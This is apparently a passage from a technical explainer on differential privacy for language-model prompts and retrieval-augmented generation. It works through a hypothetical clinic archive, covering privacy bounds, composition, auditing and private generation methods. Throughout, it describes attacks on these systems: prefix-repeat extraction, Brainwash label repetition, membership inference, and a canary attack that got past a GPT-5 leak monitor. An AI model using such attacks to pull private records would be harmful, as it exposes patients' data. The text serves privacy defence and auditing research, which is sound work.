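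Some papers define the pair by removing a record instead of replacing it. Replacing a letter means removing one and adding another, so a guarantee of ε for removal may give only 2ε for replacement. The same reported value, such as ε = 3, may therefore mean different protection in different papers.

The probabilities come from randomness inside the system, but ordinary random sampling of tokens doesn't provide enough of it. Suppose the model reproduces the rest of the letter word for word 30% of the time when the letter is in the prompt, and one time in a billion when it isn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 300 million, so with δ = 0, ε is at least 19.5. Private systems therefore add noise, usually while combining answers from several prompts.

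A safe allowance δ must also be far smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of records. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, describe the usual practice of setting δ below 1/n, which is 0.0002 for an archive of 5,000 letters. A system that prints each letter in full with a probability of 0.0001, and otherwise ignores the archive, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.0001, yet on average it prints one patient's letter in every two replies.

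### The limit on any membership test

Whatever method the clerk uses, it sorts replies into those that lead to the verdict "member" and those that don't. Let S be the first group. The TPR is then the probability of S when the letter is present, and the FPR is the probability of S when it is absent. Putting these into the definition gives

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

*That which we call private* (2019) uses this inequality to bound the advantage of attacks on trained models, and the inequality applies equally to prompts. With ε = 1, δ = 0 and an FPR of 1%, no attack can identify more than 2.7% of members. Kulkarni and colleagues' repeat attack identified 92.5% at that FPR when it had the exact text of news articles and targeted an undefended Pythia model.

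A limit on the advantage, TPR − FPR, takes one more step. Applying the definition to the "non-member" replies, with D and D′ swapped, gives a second inequality. With δ = 0, the two are

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR and 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR).

Adding them and writing A for the advantage gives 1 + A ≤ e^ε × (1 − A), and therefore

A ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

Humphries and colleagues prove the general version, which has an extra 2δ in the numerator.

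The same two inequalities limit the AUC. On a plot of TPR against FPR, each is a straight line that the ROC curve can't cross. The lines meet where the FPR is 1/(1 + e^ε) and the TPR is e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The best possible curve runs straight from (0, 0) to that point and then to (1, 1), and the area beneath it is

AUC ≤ e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

This is also the highest possible accuracy on a balanced test.

| ε | Highest advantage | Highest AUC | Highest TPR at 1% FPR |
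|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 20% |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.9997 | 99.97% |

The guarantee also limits how much an attacker can learn from a flag. The TPR can be at most e^ε times the FPR, so a flag can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε. If the clerk starts with even odds that Ines Vale's letter is in the prompt, a flag can raise the probability to at most 73% at ε = 1 and 95% at ε = 3. For the thief with letters about 400 patients, four of them in the prompt, a flag can raise the probability from 1% to at most 2.7% at ε = 1 and 17% at ε = 3.

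### Low leakage at ε = 8

At ε = 8, the guarantee allows an almost perfect attack. Yet *Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* reports that the repeat attack had an AUC of around 0.6 or less at ε = 1, 3 and 8. The guarantee is too weak at ε = 8 to explain that result, so something else must have weakened the attack.

One likely cause is the way the system combines answers. In a test with four non-members for every member, the attack's AUC was only 0.592 against a version that combined answers from several prompts without privacy noise. *ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) examined this effect by varying the number of prompts. The measured leakage was close to the theoretical limit with a single prompt, but with more prompts, combining the answers partly hid the record even when ε was infinite.

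Protection may also be stronger when the attacker knows less. In *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?*, Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) call the guarantee at ε ≥ 7 "essentially vacuous" but note that it covers an attacker who knows every record except one. They analysed a more typical attacker, who knows only that the private set is a random half of some larger group. For certain groups, a common differentially private method with ε = 7.5 limited this attacker's accuracy to 52.5%, the same limit as a guarantee of ε = 0.1.

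That protection is real, but it depends on the group. In their simulations, it was strongest when the records resembled each other and weaker when some stood out. The clinic would also lose some of this protection if the other three letters leaked. A clinic that chooses ε = 8 because a repeat attack failed is relying on these circumstances rather than on the guarantee.

### Why a better score can't beat the limit

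The clerk can score a reply by shared words, by embeddings or by entailment, and can compare it with the paper copy of the letter. None of these methods can beat the limit, because of a property called post-processing. For any calculation f, if the clerk flags the letter when f(reply) falls in some range, the replies that lead to a flag form a set S, and the definition covers every set of replies. Kairouz and colleagues also prove this for calculations that use randomness.

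Differential privacy covers refusals as well as other replies, so if the system meets the definition, the clerk can't learn much from whether it refuses. This is an advantage over an overlap filter, which can reveal a letter's presence by blocking a copy of it.

The calculation must not use the private records again. For example, a system could choose a few keywords with differential privacy and then have a model turn them into a summary. The guarantee covers the summary if the model sees only the keywords and the user's message. If the developer also gives the model the original letters to improve the wording, the guarantee no longer covers the summary.

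### How repeated prefixes use up the protection

Each new reply can reveal a little more about the private text. Thomas Steinke, in *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022), compares the total privacy loss to a budget that a designer must divide among the parts of a system. The simplest rule is to add the losses, so k replies that are each (ε, δ)-private are together (kε, kδ)-private. Kairouz and colleagues state this rule for an attacker who chooses each message after seeing the earlier replies.

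Suppose each reply from the clinic's assistant is differentially private with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, and the clerk sends many different openings of Ines Vale's letter. In the worst case the definition allows, a reply might mention a particular symptom 52.5% of the time if her letter is present and 47.5% if it is absent, a ratio of e^0.1. The clerk learns almost nothing from one reply. But over 1,000 independent replies, the expected number of mentions is 525 if the letter is present and 475 if it is absent. A clerk who guesses that it is present when more than half the replies mention the symptom is right about 94% of the time.

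Kairouz and colleagues derived the exact limit for any number of replies. The table applies it to this example.

| Replies | Total ε by addition | Highest accuracy, from total ε | Highest accuracy, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 73% | 56% |
| 100 | 10 | almost 100% | 69% |
| 300 | 30 | almost 100% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 100 | almost 100% | 94% |

Addition is safe but pessimistic. A widely used formula gives a tighter total in exchange for a small extra allowance δ̃:

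total ε = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ̃)).

With δ̃ = 0.00001, the total for 100 replies falls from 10 to 5.9. For ten replies, the formula gives 1.6, which is worse than the 1.0 from addition, so an operator should use whichever is lower.

Three hundred replies is realistic, because one of Kulkarni and colleagues' attacks may send a request for every word of a letter. Accuracy also understates the damage: at a false positive rate of 1%, the best attack on one reply identifies 1.1% of members, and the best attack on 300 replies identifies about 28%.

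A published ε therefore means little without the number of replies it covers. For instance, *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves its guarantee for a single query. If the clerk can use several accounts or share results with a colleague, the clinic has to count everyone's requests together, including those from honest doctors. Storing a reply and returning it when someone sends the same message again adds no privacy loss, but the clerk can get around that by changing a word.

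### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee protects a single record, and one person may have several. Suppose the archive has five letters about Ines Vale and the system has ε = 1 for each letter. To hide all five, the guarantee has to cover five changes, so ε becomes 5 and the highest possible advantage rises from 0.46 to 0.99. If δ isn't zero, it also grows, by more than a factor of five. *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) calls this group privacy and lists it as a basic property alongside composition and post-processing.

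The clinic could define a record as everything it holds about one patient, but the system would then need to limit the combined influence of all five letters. In *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search*, Koskela, Kulkarni and Zumot (2025) avoid this problem in their experiments by keeping one question and answer per passage and assuming that each record belongs to a different user.

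Other people's records can also reveal facts about a patient. Her brother's letter might mention that she has Huntington's disease. Humphries and colleagues explain that the usual limits on membership attacks assume independent records, because differential privacy restricts what one record contributes, not what related records reveal about it. They tested attacks on trained models in which members and non-members came from different groups, such as patients from different health regions. When they used a clustering algorithm to separate the two groups, the attacks could identify members perfectly despite private training. An insurer might similarly guess that a letter belongs to the clinic's archive because it resembles the others there.

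The guarantee also doesn't cover text from the model's training. Tang and colleagues treat all training data as public and protect only the database. If someone had posted Ines Vale's letter online and the model had memorised it, the model could complete it equally well with or without the clinic's copy. The clerk would still read the letter even though the system satisfied the definition.

Differential privacy also doesn't hide true facts about a population. Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* describes the aim as revealing accurate statistics about a group while preserving the privacy of individuals. Suppose the assistant's replies show that most patients referred with falls, clumsiness and a change of mood later test positive. The insurer could apply that pattern to Ines Vale and raise her premium. It could do so even if the clinic had never received her letter, so the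 harm doesn't come from the inclusion of her record.

### Why retrieval is hard to protect

Random selection makes a private system more private, because most records play no part in any given reply. Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, analyse this effect for several kinds of sampling. *Lemmas of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the formula for a system that is (ε, δ)-private on the selected records:

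ε′ = ln(1 + p(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = pδ,

where p is the highest chance that any one record has of being selected.

If the clinic picks four of its 5,000 letters at random for each reply, p is 0.0008. An ε of 3 then falls to 0.015, and an ε of 8 falls to 1.2. *Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* also gives a rule of thumb, ε′ ≈ pε, though it uses the exact formula for its own accounting. The rule is accurate only when ε is small. For ε = 8, it gives 0.0064, about 1/190 of the exact value.

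Retrieval removes this benefit because the system always selects the letters closest to the user's message, and the clerk can write a message to which Ines Vale's letter is the closest. For her letter, p is then 1, and the formula gives ε′ = ε. The clinic can't simply return to random selection, because random letters may be irrelevant to the user's question. Koskela and colleagues note that irrelevant examples can make answers worse than no examples at all.

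They keep retrieval and give each record its own privacy budget. The system uses a record's budget only when it retrieves that record, and it stops using the record before its total use would exceed the budget. In their text-classification tests, they set the budget so that each record could be used only once.

The proof also requires that changing one record has little effect on what the search returns. If Ines Vale's letter is missing, the next-closest letter takes its place, and the other results must stay the same. A search that compares the query with every record meets this condition, but faster approximate searches might not. Koskela and colleagues leave those for future work.

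For the clinic, individual budgets would stop the clerk from testing the same letter indefinitely. They would also let a malicious user use up a letter's budget, making the letter unavailable when a doctor needed it. And the assistant could never tell users that a letter had reached its limit, because that would confirm the letter was in the archive.

### What an audit can prove

A proof of differential privacy sets a ceiling on leakage, but only if the proof is right and the software follows it. An audit attacks the finished system to see how much really leaks, which sets a floor. Rearranging the earlier inequalities, with δ = 0, turns the error rates of an attack into a minimum value for ε:

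ε ≥ the larger of ln(TPR/FPR) and ln((1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR)).

An attack with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 1% shows that ε is at least 4.1, so a developer who claimed ε = 3 must have made a mistake. A weaker attack with an AUC of 0.6 shows only that ε is at least ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The true value could still be 8, because a better attack might extract more information.

Auditors therefore try to create the worst case. Wen and colleagues attacked ordinary records, which Choi, Cao and colleagues point out can understate the risk to unusual ones. Choi, Cao and colleagues instead use a canary, an artificial record that is easy to recognise, such as one containing a random string of characters. They add it to the private data half the time and send messages designed to reveal whether it is there. In one test, GPT-5 checked the replies for leaks and stopped an attack that openly asked for private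 text, but the canary attack still identified correctly, in every case, whether the canary was present.

The auditor in *SnapAudit* (Xia, Liu and Xiong, 2025) collects the model's answers before the system adds noise, then simulates the noise hundreds of thousands of times. For a system that takes a private vote on a label, with a claimed ε of 8, the audit showed a leakage of at least 7.9, close to the theoretical limit. A strong enough attacker can therefore gain nearly all the advantage that the guarantee allows at ε = 8.

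Their audits also found two methods that leaked more than their claimed ε allowed. The voting system had a measured ε of 17.3 against a claimed 16 when a common formula was used to set the amount of noise. A method that averages embeddings had a measured ε of about 13 against a claimed 8 when it used only one group of examples, because its designers had underestimated how far one record could move the average.

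The number of trials limits what an audit can find. If an attack makes no mistakes on 100 members and 100 non-members, the true FPR could still be about 3%, so the test can't demonstrate an ε much above 3.5. Showing an ε of 8 takes roughly 9,000 non-member trials without a false alarm. Auditors of trained models save effort by planting many canaries in one training run, a technique that *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes. A prompt with four letters is too small to hold many canaries, but rebuilding a prompt takes much less compute than retraining a model.

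The clinic could use the repeat attack itself as an audit. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) do something similar with fine-tuned models in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*. They give the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and check whether it produces the next ten. They then subtract the number of successes on canaries the model never saw, to correct for lucky guesses. They also suggest inserting the same canary several times to test how well a system protects a secret that several records share. The clinic could similarly invent a patient, add five letters about her, and check whether the assistant reveals details about her when one letter would not have been enough.

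## Methods that generate text under differential privacy, and what they cost

Differential privacy depends on random noise, but there is no obvious way to add a random number to a sentence. Most private methods therefore get many answers from the model, each based on different records, and add noise while combining them.

### One letter, one answer

Researchers call this approach sample and aggregate. Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith introduced it in 2007 for data analysis in general. The clinic could apply it as follows:

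1. Divide 40 letters among ten prompts, four to a prompt, so that no letter is in more than one.
2. Send the user's message to the model ten times, once with each prompt.
3. Reduce the ten answers to something countable, such as labels, words or groups of similar answers.
4. Add random noise to the counts and base the reply on the result.

Ines Vale's letter can then change only one of the ten answers. Kulkarni and colleagues' defence combines answers in a similar way but adds no noise. The noise matters when the counts are close. Without it, if five answers mention falls and five mention tremor, one letter could decide which word is chosen, and a clerk who had set up such a tie could tell from the result whether Vale's letter was included.

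For a given ε, the noise stays the same size regardless of the number of answers, so it distorts the result less when there are more answers. Koskela and colleagues had few answers in their classification tests, where ten prompts voted on a label. At ε = 0.5, the noise on each label's total had to have a standard deviation of about 10, as large as the number of votes. Even a unanimous vote would then beat any given rival label only about 76% of the time. With 100 prompts, a unanimous vote would almost always win, but every request would take 100 model calls.

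### Synthetic text made in advance

The clinic could use its letters once, to produce artificial ones, and give the assistant only the artificial letters. The clerk could then send any number of prefixes without adding to the privacy loss, because the assistant would only be post-processing the artificial letters.

Xinyu Tang and colleagues designed a method for generating demonstrations under differential privacy in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning with Differentially Private Few-Shot Generation* (2023). The model writes an artificial example one token at a time. At each step, it scores every possible next token under several prompts, each containing different private examples. The method averages the scores, adds noise and picks the token with the highest result. Koskela and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computing and requires token scores, which many services don't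 provide.

Averaging over randomly chosen letters keeps what they have in common and loses the details. That might be enough to show a model how a summary should look, but an archive for answering questions needs facts. Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, address this by grouping similar documents before generating anything. Their method, DP-SynRAG, worked as follows in a test on medical records:

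1. A language model picked ten keywords from each document. The method counted how many documents had each keyword, added noise to the counts and kept the 500 most frequent words.
2. Each of those words defined a group of documents containing it. A document could join up to five groups, starting with the rarest words.
3. In each group, the method calculated a noisy average embedding and kept roughly the 80 documents closest to it.
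4. The model rephrased those documents together, with each one in its own prompt. For every new token, the method limited each document's scores to a narrow range, added them up and drew a token at random according to the totals.
5. A model discarded synthetic texts that lacked useful information.

Step 4 needs no added noise because drawing the token at random already provides the uncertainty. If zᵢ(t) is document i's score for token t, limited to between −c and c, then

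P(t) is proportional to exp(Σ zᵢ(t)/τ),

where τ is the temperature, a setting that makes the draw more or less random. Removing one document changes each token's total by at most c, so it can change the probabilities only slightly.

### What a budget of ε = 10 buys

Mori and colleagues prove a formula for the total privacy loss. It uses ρ, a measure of loss that is easier to add up than ε:

ρ = K/(2σₕ²) + L × [ε_θ²/8 + 1/(2σ_μ²) + (T/2) × (c/τ)²]

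ε = ρ + √(4ρ ln(1/δ)).

The first term of ρ accounts for counting K keywords per document with noise σₕ. The terms in brackets account for choosing a similarity cut-off (ε_θ), averaging the embeddings with noise σ_μ, and generating T tokens. L multiplies the brackets because a document can contribute to L groups.

The medical test had ε = 10 and δ = 0.001, which gives ρ ≈ 2.20. Counting keywords used 0.1 of that. With L = 5, T = 70 and τ = 1, about 0.41 remained for writing each group's text. Setting 35c² equal to 0.41 gives c ≈ 0.11. (The paper lists a combined cost of 0.009 for the cut-off and the average embedding, but its own value of ε_θ = 0.4 makes the cut-off alone cost 0.02. Correcting this hardly changes c.)

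This small c means that many documents have to agree before a detail gets into the synthetic text. Suppose a document gives its preferred token a score of 0.11 and every other token −0.11. It makes the preferred token only e^0.22, or about 1.25, times as likely relative to any other. Phi-4-mini, one of the models in the test, chooses from about 200,000 tokens. If n documents all prefer the same token, its probability is

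e^(0.22n) / (e^(0.22n) + 200,000).

This is less than 1% for 30 documents, about half for 55 and over 99% for 80. Real documents seldom agree on every token, so the estimate is rough, but it fits the results reasonably well. When at most 30 documents in the database named the correct disease, Phi-4-mini answered less than 1% of questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 26% with 30 to 60 documents, 64% with 60 to 90, and 79% with more than 150.

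A symptom that appears in dozens of letters in the clinic's archive could appear in the generated text, but Ines Vale's four falls since March would almost certainly be missing, so even her own doctor couldn't get them from the assistant. Mori and colleagues regard poor answers about rare diseases as inherent to privacy, because reliable answers would reveal that someone in the database has the disease. The same reasoning applies to details about one patient.

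The table gives the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The medical test used invented diseases, so they couldn't have been in the model's training data. "Noise in each reply" refers to DP-RAG, a method by Nicolas Grislain.

| Test | No database | DP-SynRAG, ε = 10 in total | Noise in each reply, ε = 10 per reply | Unprotected RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented diseases | 0% | 61.3% | 48.9% | 86.2% |
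| Film recommendations | 43.6% | 54.1% | 56.8% | 70.8% |
| Quiz questions | 88.2% | 91.2% | 84.9% | 95.1% |

DP-SynRAG did better than DP-RAG on two of the three tests with a far smaller total privacy budget (ε). The medical test had 1,000 questions, so adding up DP-RAG's ε for each question gives a total of about 10,000. When both methods had the same total budget, they performed similarly on a single question, but DP-RAG failed completely by 20 questions, even with a total ε of 20. Two older ways of making synthetic text, which don't group documents by topic, scored 0% on the invented diseases.

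Grouping also uses up privacy, because a document that contributes to five groups uses some of its privacy budget in each. Limiting every document to one group leaves more budget for that group, but it cut accuracy on the invented diseases from 61% to 29% because many documents ended up in unsuitable groups.

The allowance δ was also too large. The medical database had 8,000 documents, so δ should be far below 1/8,000 (0.000125), but it was 0.001. With the same noise and a safer δ of 0.00001, the formula gives ε ≈ 12.3.

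The researchers also checked whether the assistant revealed patients' names. They asked 100 questions of the form "who is the patient diagnosed with this disease?" and counted full names from the database in the replies. Unprotected RAG with Llama 3.1 gave 81, while DP-SynRAG gave an average of one. Some of DP-SynRAG's matches may be coincidences, since its synthetic texts often contain invented names. The test used only direct questions, and an attacker who has the opening of a record might do better against the unprotected system.

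Generating the synthetic medical database took about 41 minutes on one graphics processor. Updating it is harder. Mori and colleagues suggest rewriting only the groups that new documents join, but this uses the older documents in those groups again, which adds to their privacy loss. A clinic that receives letters every day would probably have to update its synthetic archive in occasional batches.

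### Keywords from private answers

A system can instead read the original records each time it answers a message and add noise to the reply. It can then use new letters immediately, but each reply uses up more of the privacy budget.

Tong Wu and colleagues introduced one such method, keyword aggregation, in 2024. Tang and Wang adapted it to RAG as DP-KSA. Their system retrieves the 80 documents closest to a question and has the model answer from each one separately. It then counts how many answers contain each word. Suppose the clerk's prefix produces 80 answers, of which 70 contain "falls", 64 "mood", 58 "clumsy" and 12 "stairs". Only one contains "Vale". A procedure called propose-test-release decides which words the system can use:

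1. **Propose** a cut-off where the counts drop sharply. Here that is after the third word, where they drop from 58 to 12. The system adds noise to this choice too.
2. **Test**, again with noise, whether the drop is greater than 2.
3. **Release** the words above the cut-off if the test passes. Otherwise, release none.

The model then writes the reply from the question and any released words, without seeing the documents again.

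The threshold is 2 because changing one letter changes one answer, which can lower the third count by one and raise the fourth by one. If the third count exceeds the fourth by more than 2, changing one letter cannot change the top three words, so the system can release them exactly.

The noise makes the requirement much stricter in practice. The system adds a random number with standard deviation 2σ to the drop and subtracts a margin large enough that an unsafe drop passes with probability at most δ. If σ is 2 and δ is 0.0001, the margin is about 15, and a drop of 17 has an even chance of passing. The drop of 46 in the example would almost certainly pass. With only ten answers, the largest possible drop would be 10, which would pass about 4% of the time. "Vale" has a count of one, so her letter alone has almost no chance of putting the name in the reply.

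DP-KSA improved answers only modestly. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on Natural Questions, the F1 score, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, was 21.7 without documents, 22.6 at ε = 2 and 25.2 at ε = 8. On TriviaQA, it rose from 55.1 without documents to 56.9 at ε = 5. Tang and Wang used only 100 questions from each dataset, so some of these gains could be due to chance. At ε = 1, the test failed so often that DP-KSA generally did no better on Natural Questions than a model without documents. Larger models made better use of the keywords, and at ε = 3 a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 nearly matched unprotected RAG.

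Most correct answers in these datasets are one to four tokens long, so a few keywords can contain the whole answer. A summary of a referral letter would lose much more. The proof also assumes that changing one document in the database changes only one of the 80 documents retrieved, which may not hold for the approximate search that Tang and Wang used in their experiments.

### Choosing among public answers

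*Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* describes a method that keeps sentences whole. For each message, the system gets 100 answers from prompts with private examples and 100 from prompts with public ones. It converts all 200 to embeddings and groups them with a differentially private clustering algorithm, which returns a noisy centre and size for each group. For each of the largest groups, the system finds the public answer closest to the centre. The model then chooses the best of these answers.

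The user therefore never sees a sentence that the model wrote from private examples. Those examples influence only which public answers reach the shortlist. This greatly limits a repeat attack, because even if one private prompt produces an exact copy of Ines Vale's letter, the system discards the copy and keeps only its small effect on the groups.

The researchers used GPT-3.5 to test the method on patients' questions to doctors, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. They compared the method with a version of keyword aggregation that also used public data.

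| Examples and method | Clustering | Keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Public examples only | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| ε = 1 | 2.82 | 2.58 |
| ε = 3 | 3.08 | 2.61 |
| ε = 8 | 3.11 | 2.71 |
| Combined answers, no noise | 3.24 | 3.12 |
| One prompt with four private examples, unprotected | 2.86 | 2.86 |

At ε = 3, the clustering method beat a single unprotected prompt, so the benefit of combining many answers outweighed the harm from the noise. Keyword aggregation did worse than public examples alone at every ε, probably because answers in this dataset are usually longer than three sentences.

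The comparison with public examples is somewhat unfair because that baseline used examples from a different medical website, while the clustering method used public examples from the same source as the private ones. Some of the clustering method's improvement may therefore come from better public data. At ε = 1, its answers also shared fewer words with doctors' real answers than the baseline's did (ROUGE-1 of 25.9 against 28.3). The private examples may have contributed almost nothing at that setting.

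Results were better for summarizing chat conversations, a task closer to the clinic's. ROUGE-1 was 32.5 with public examples from another dataset, 36.6 at ε = 1 and 39.9 at ε = 8, compared with 41.4 when the system combined answers without noise. The clinic would still need public letters similar to its own and about 200 model calls for each summary.

### Adding noise token by token

Other methods protect each token as the model writes it. DPSparseVoteRAG, by Koga, Wu and Chaudhuri, runs the model on several prompts with different documents and chooses the next token by a vote among the outputs. It uses privacy budget only for tokens that the model would have written differently without the documents.

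In *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026) attacked this method with requests designed to extract text. They sent each request ten times and counted any success as a leak. On a collection of web pages, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, unprotected RAG had 358 leaks. DPSparseVoteRAG had 203 at ε = 20, 79 at ε = 10, 33 at ε = 5 and none at ε = 1. The choice of ε can therefore make a large practical difference, though an attacker who knows a prefix of the text might get different results.

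On questions about legal cases, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 had an F1 score of 97.3 with unprotected documents and 90.2 with no documents. With DPSparseVoteRAG at ε = 1, the lowest setting, it scored 88.4, slightly worse than with no documents.

Yao and colleagues argue that formal guarantees may be more than operators need to stop current attacks. They propose multiplying all embeddings by a secret random matrix, which slightly changes what the search finds. With this defence, 23 items leaked from the web pages, and the generated text was more fluent than DPSparseVoteRAG's at any ε they tried. The defence also cut the success of E-MIA, the membership attack that uses exam questions, from 0.843 to 0.003 on the same collection. But it has no formal guarantee, and the researchers show that the matrix roughly preserves the distances between texts. A prefix taken from Ines Vale's letter should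 therefore still retrieve the letter, putting the original text in the model's context. A repeat attack would be a useful test of this defence.

*Privacy-Aware Decoding* also adds noise as the model generates text, mostly to tokens that seem risky. Its formal guarantee covers a single response, so the privacy loss still adds up if the clerk sends many prefixes.

### A separate budget for each letter

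Koskela and colleagues, who count privacy loss only for the records that the system retrieves, compared this approach with keyword aggregation on randomly chosen examples, using questions about invoices and Wikipedia passages. Retrieving the closest examples gave better answers for the same ε. Those answers also improved in many cases as ε rose, while answers from random examples changed little, which suggests that the random examples weren't much use to begin with.

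Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Private-RAG*, extend the idea to long series of questions. Their basic method, MURAG, works like this:

1. Give each letter enough budget for M replies, at a cost of ε_q per reply.
2. When a message arrives, find every letter whose similarity to it is above a fixed threshold and that still has enough budget.
3. Charge each of those letters ε_q.
4. Pass the k most similar ones to any private method for answering a single question.

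Each letter's total loss is then at most M × ε_q, however many questions users ask. The threshold has to be fixed because the accounting requires that one letter's charges don't depend on the other letters. If the system charged only the k closest letters, removing one would make it charge the next-closest instead.

Suppose the clinic gives each of its 5,000 letters a total privacy budget of ε = 3 and each reply uses 0.5 from every letter it draws on, so M is 6. If each reply draws on the budgets of 80 letters, the archive can support at most 5,000 × 6/80 = 375 replies. If each reply drew on the budgets of all the letters, the archive could support only six. But a busy assistant might write 375 replies in a few days, and the budgets of the most useful letters would run out first.

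A fixed threshold can also draw on the privacy budgets of far more letters than the answer needs. A second version, MURAG-ADA, uses part of ε_q to choose a threshold for each message. It counts letters in bands of similarity, starting with the most similar, and adds noise to each count. It stops when the running total reaches k, so letters in the remaining bands lose none of their budget. The researchers expected this to help most when questions overlap and compete for the same documents.

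Wu and colleagues report reasonable accuracy over hundreds of questions with a total ε of about 10, whereas adding up the ε of each reply could require a total of 1,000. Their main tests used about 20 million Wikipedia documents, and the questions in two of the datasets were unrelated, so most retrieved documents were relevant to only one or two questions. The clinic's small archive, all about one disease, would use up its budgets much faster.

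The researchers report that their methods, at ε = 10, defended effectively against a strong membership attack that uses many questions. The privacy guarantee at ε = 10 is too weak to explain this protection by itself.

### Repeat attacks on synthetic demonstrations

Wen and colleagues tested their attacks on demonstrations generated with Xinyu Tang and colleagues' method. The Repeat attack did little better than guessing, but the demonstrations were gibberish, including one that began "Users Admin ApollosemblingIC negatives".

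This is probably because the researchers let only one private record contribute to the synthetic text, so sample and aggregate had no other records to hide it among. A private method must produce nearly the same text without that record, so it can keep almost nothing from it. The result shows, unsurprisingly, that Repeat fails when there is nothing to copy. It doesn't show how well the attack would work against readable demonstrations made from many records. Wen and colleagues also don't state the ε they used or how well the model did its task with these demonstrations.

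Brainwash, which repeats a wrong label until the model adopts it, still had an advantage of 0.228, equivalent to about 61% accuracy. This may be because the synthetic example kept the original's label. If so, the model would probably need more repetitions of a wrong label before adopting it, which could let the attacker separate some members from non-members even though the text was meaningless. The privacy guarantee would then have covered the text but not the label. If it covered both, with δ = 0, an advantage of 0.228 would imply an ε of at least 0.46.

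The researchers then added their other two defences, the instruction and the rewording of replies. The instruction weakened Brainwash further but hardly affected Repeat, and the rewording weakened Repeat further. The three defences together cut the hybrid attack's accuracy from about 80% to 56%. A clinic shouldn't expect the same result with useful demonstrations, because the gibberish had already removed most of what Repeat could detect.

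### Repeat attacks on combined answers

*Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* tests the repeat attack on a system that gives readable answers. The private system used ten prompts with two private examples each, compared with 100 prompts of four examples each in the tests of answer quality. The unprotected system used for comparison had 20 examples in a single prompt. The table gives the attack's AUC against an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

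| System | 40 members, 40 non-members | 40 members, 160 non-members |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 0.532 | 0.533 |
| ε = 3 | 0.558 | 0.538 |
| ε = 8 | 0.593 | 0.564 |
| Combined answers, no noise | 0.624 | 0.588 |
| One unprotected prompt | 0.714 | 0.733 |

Results on an OpenAI model were similar.

With so few records, these figures are imprecise. If an attack is only guessing, the standard error of its AUC with m members and n non-members is

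√((m + n + 1)/(12mn)).

This is 0.065 for the test with 40 non-members and 0.051 for the one with 160. Guessing would produce an AUC between about 0.37 and 0.63 in 95% of the smaller tests, and between about 0.40 and 0.60 in 95% of the larger ones. Every result in the table except those for the unprotected prompt falls within these ranges. The attack may still have done better than guessing. At ε = 8, for example, the larger test is also compatible with a true AUC of 0.65.

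The test can show that the whole system helps, but not that the noise does. In the larger version, the AUC was 0.20 lower at ε = 1 than for the unprotected prompt, which is almost three times the standard error of the difference if the two errors are independent. At ε = 8, the AUC was only 0.024 lower than without noise, about a third of the standard error. Reliably detecting a gap that small would take more than 2,000 members and as many non-members. The AUC rises with ε in both columns, as the theory predicts, but the two tests may have used the same 40 members, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

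The attack was also fairly basic. It compared embeddings of the whole text, including the opening words the attacker had supplied. One failed attempt still had a similarity score of 0.764, even though the model generated an ending about a couple who broke up over their life goals and the patient had asked about unprotected sex and a possible health problem. Focusing the comparison on distinctive details might have revealed more leakage.

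With at most 160 non-members, the test was also too small to show whether a few patients were badly exposed.
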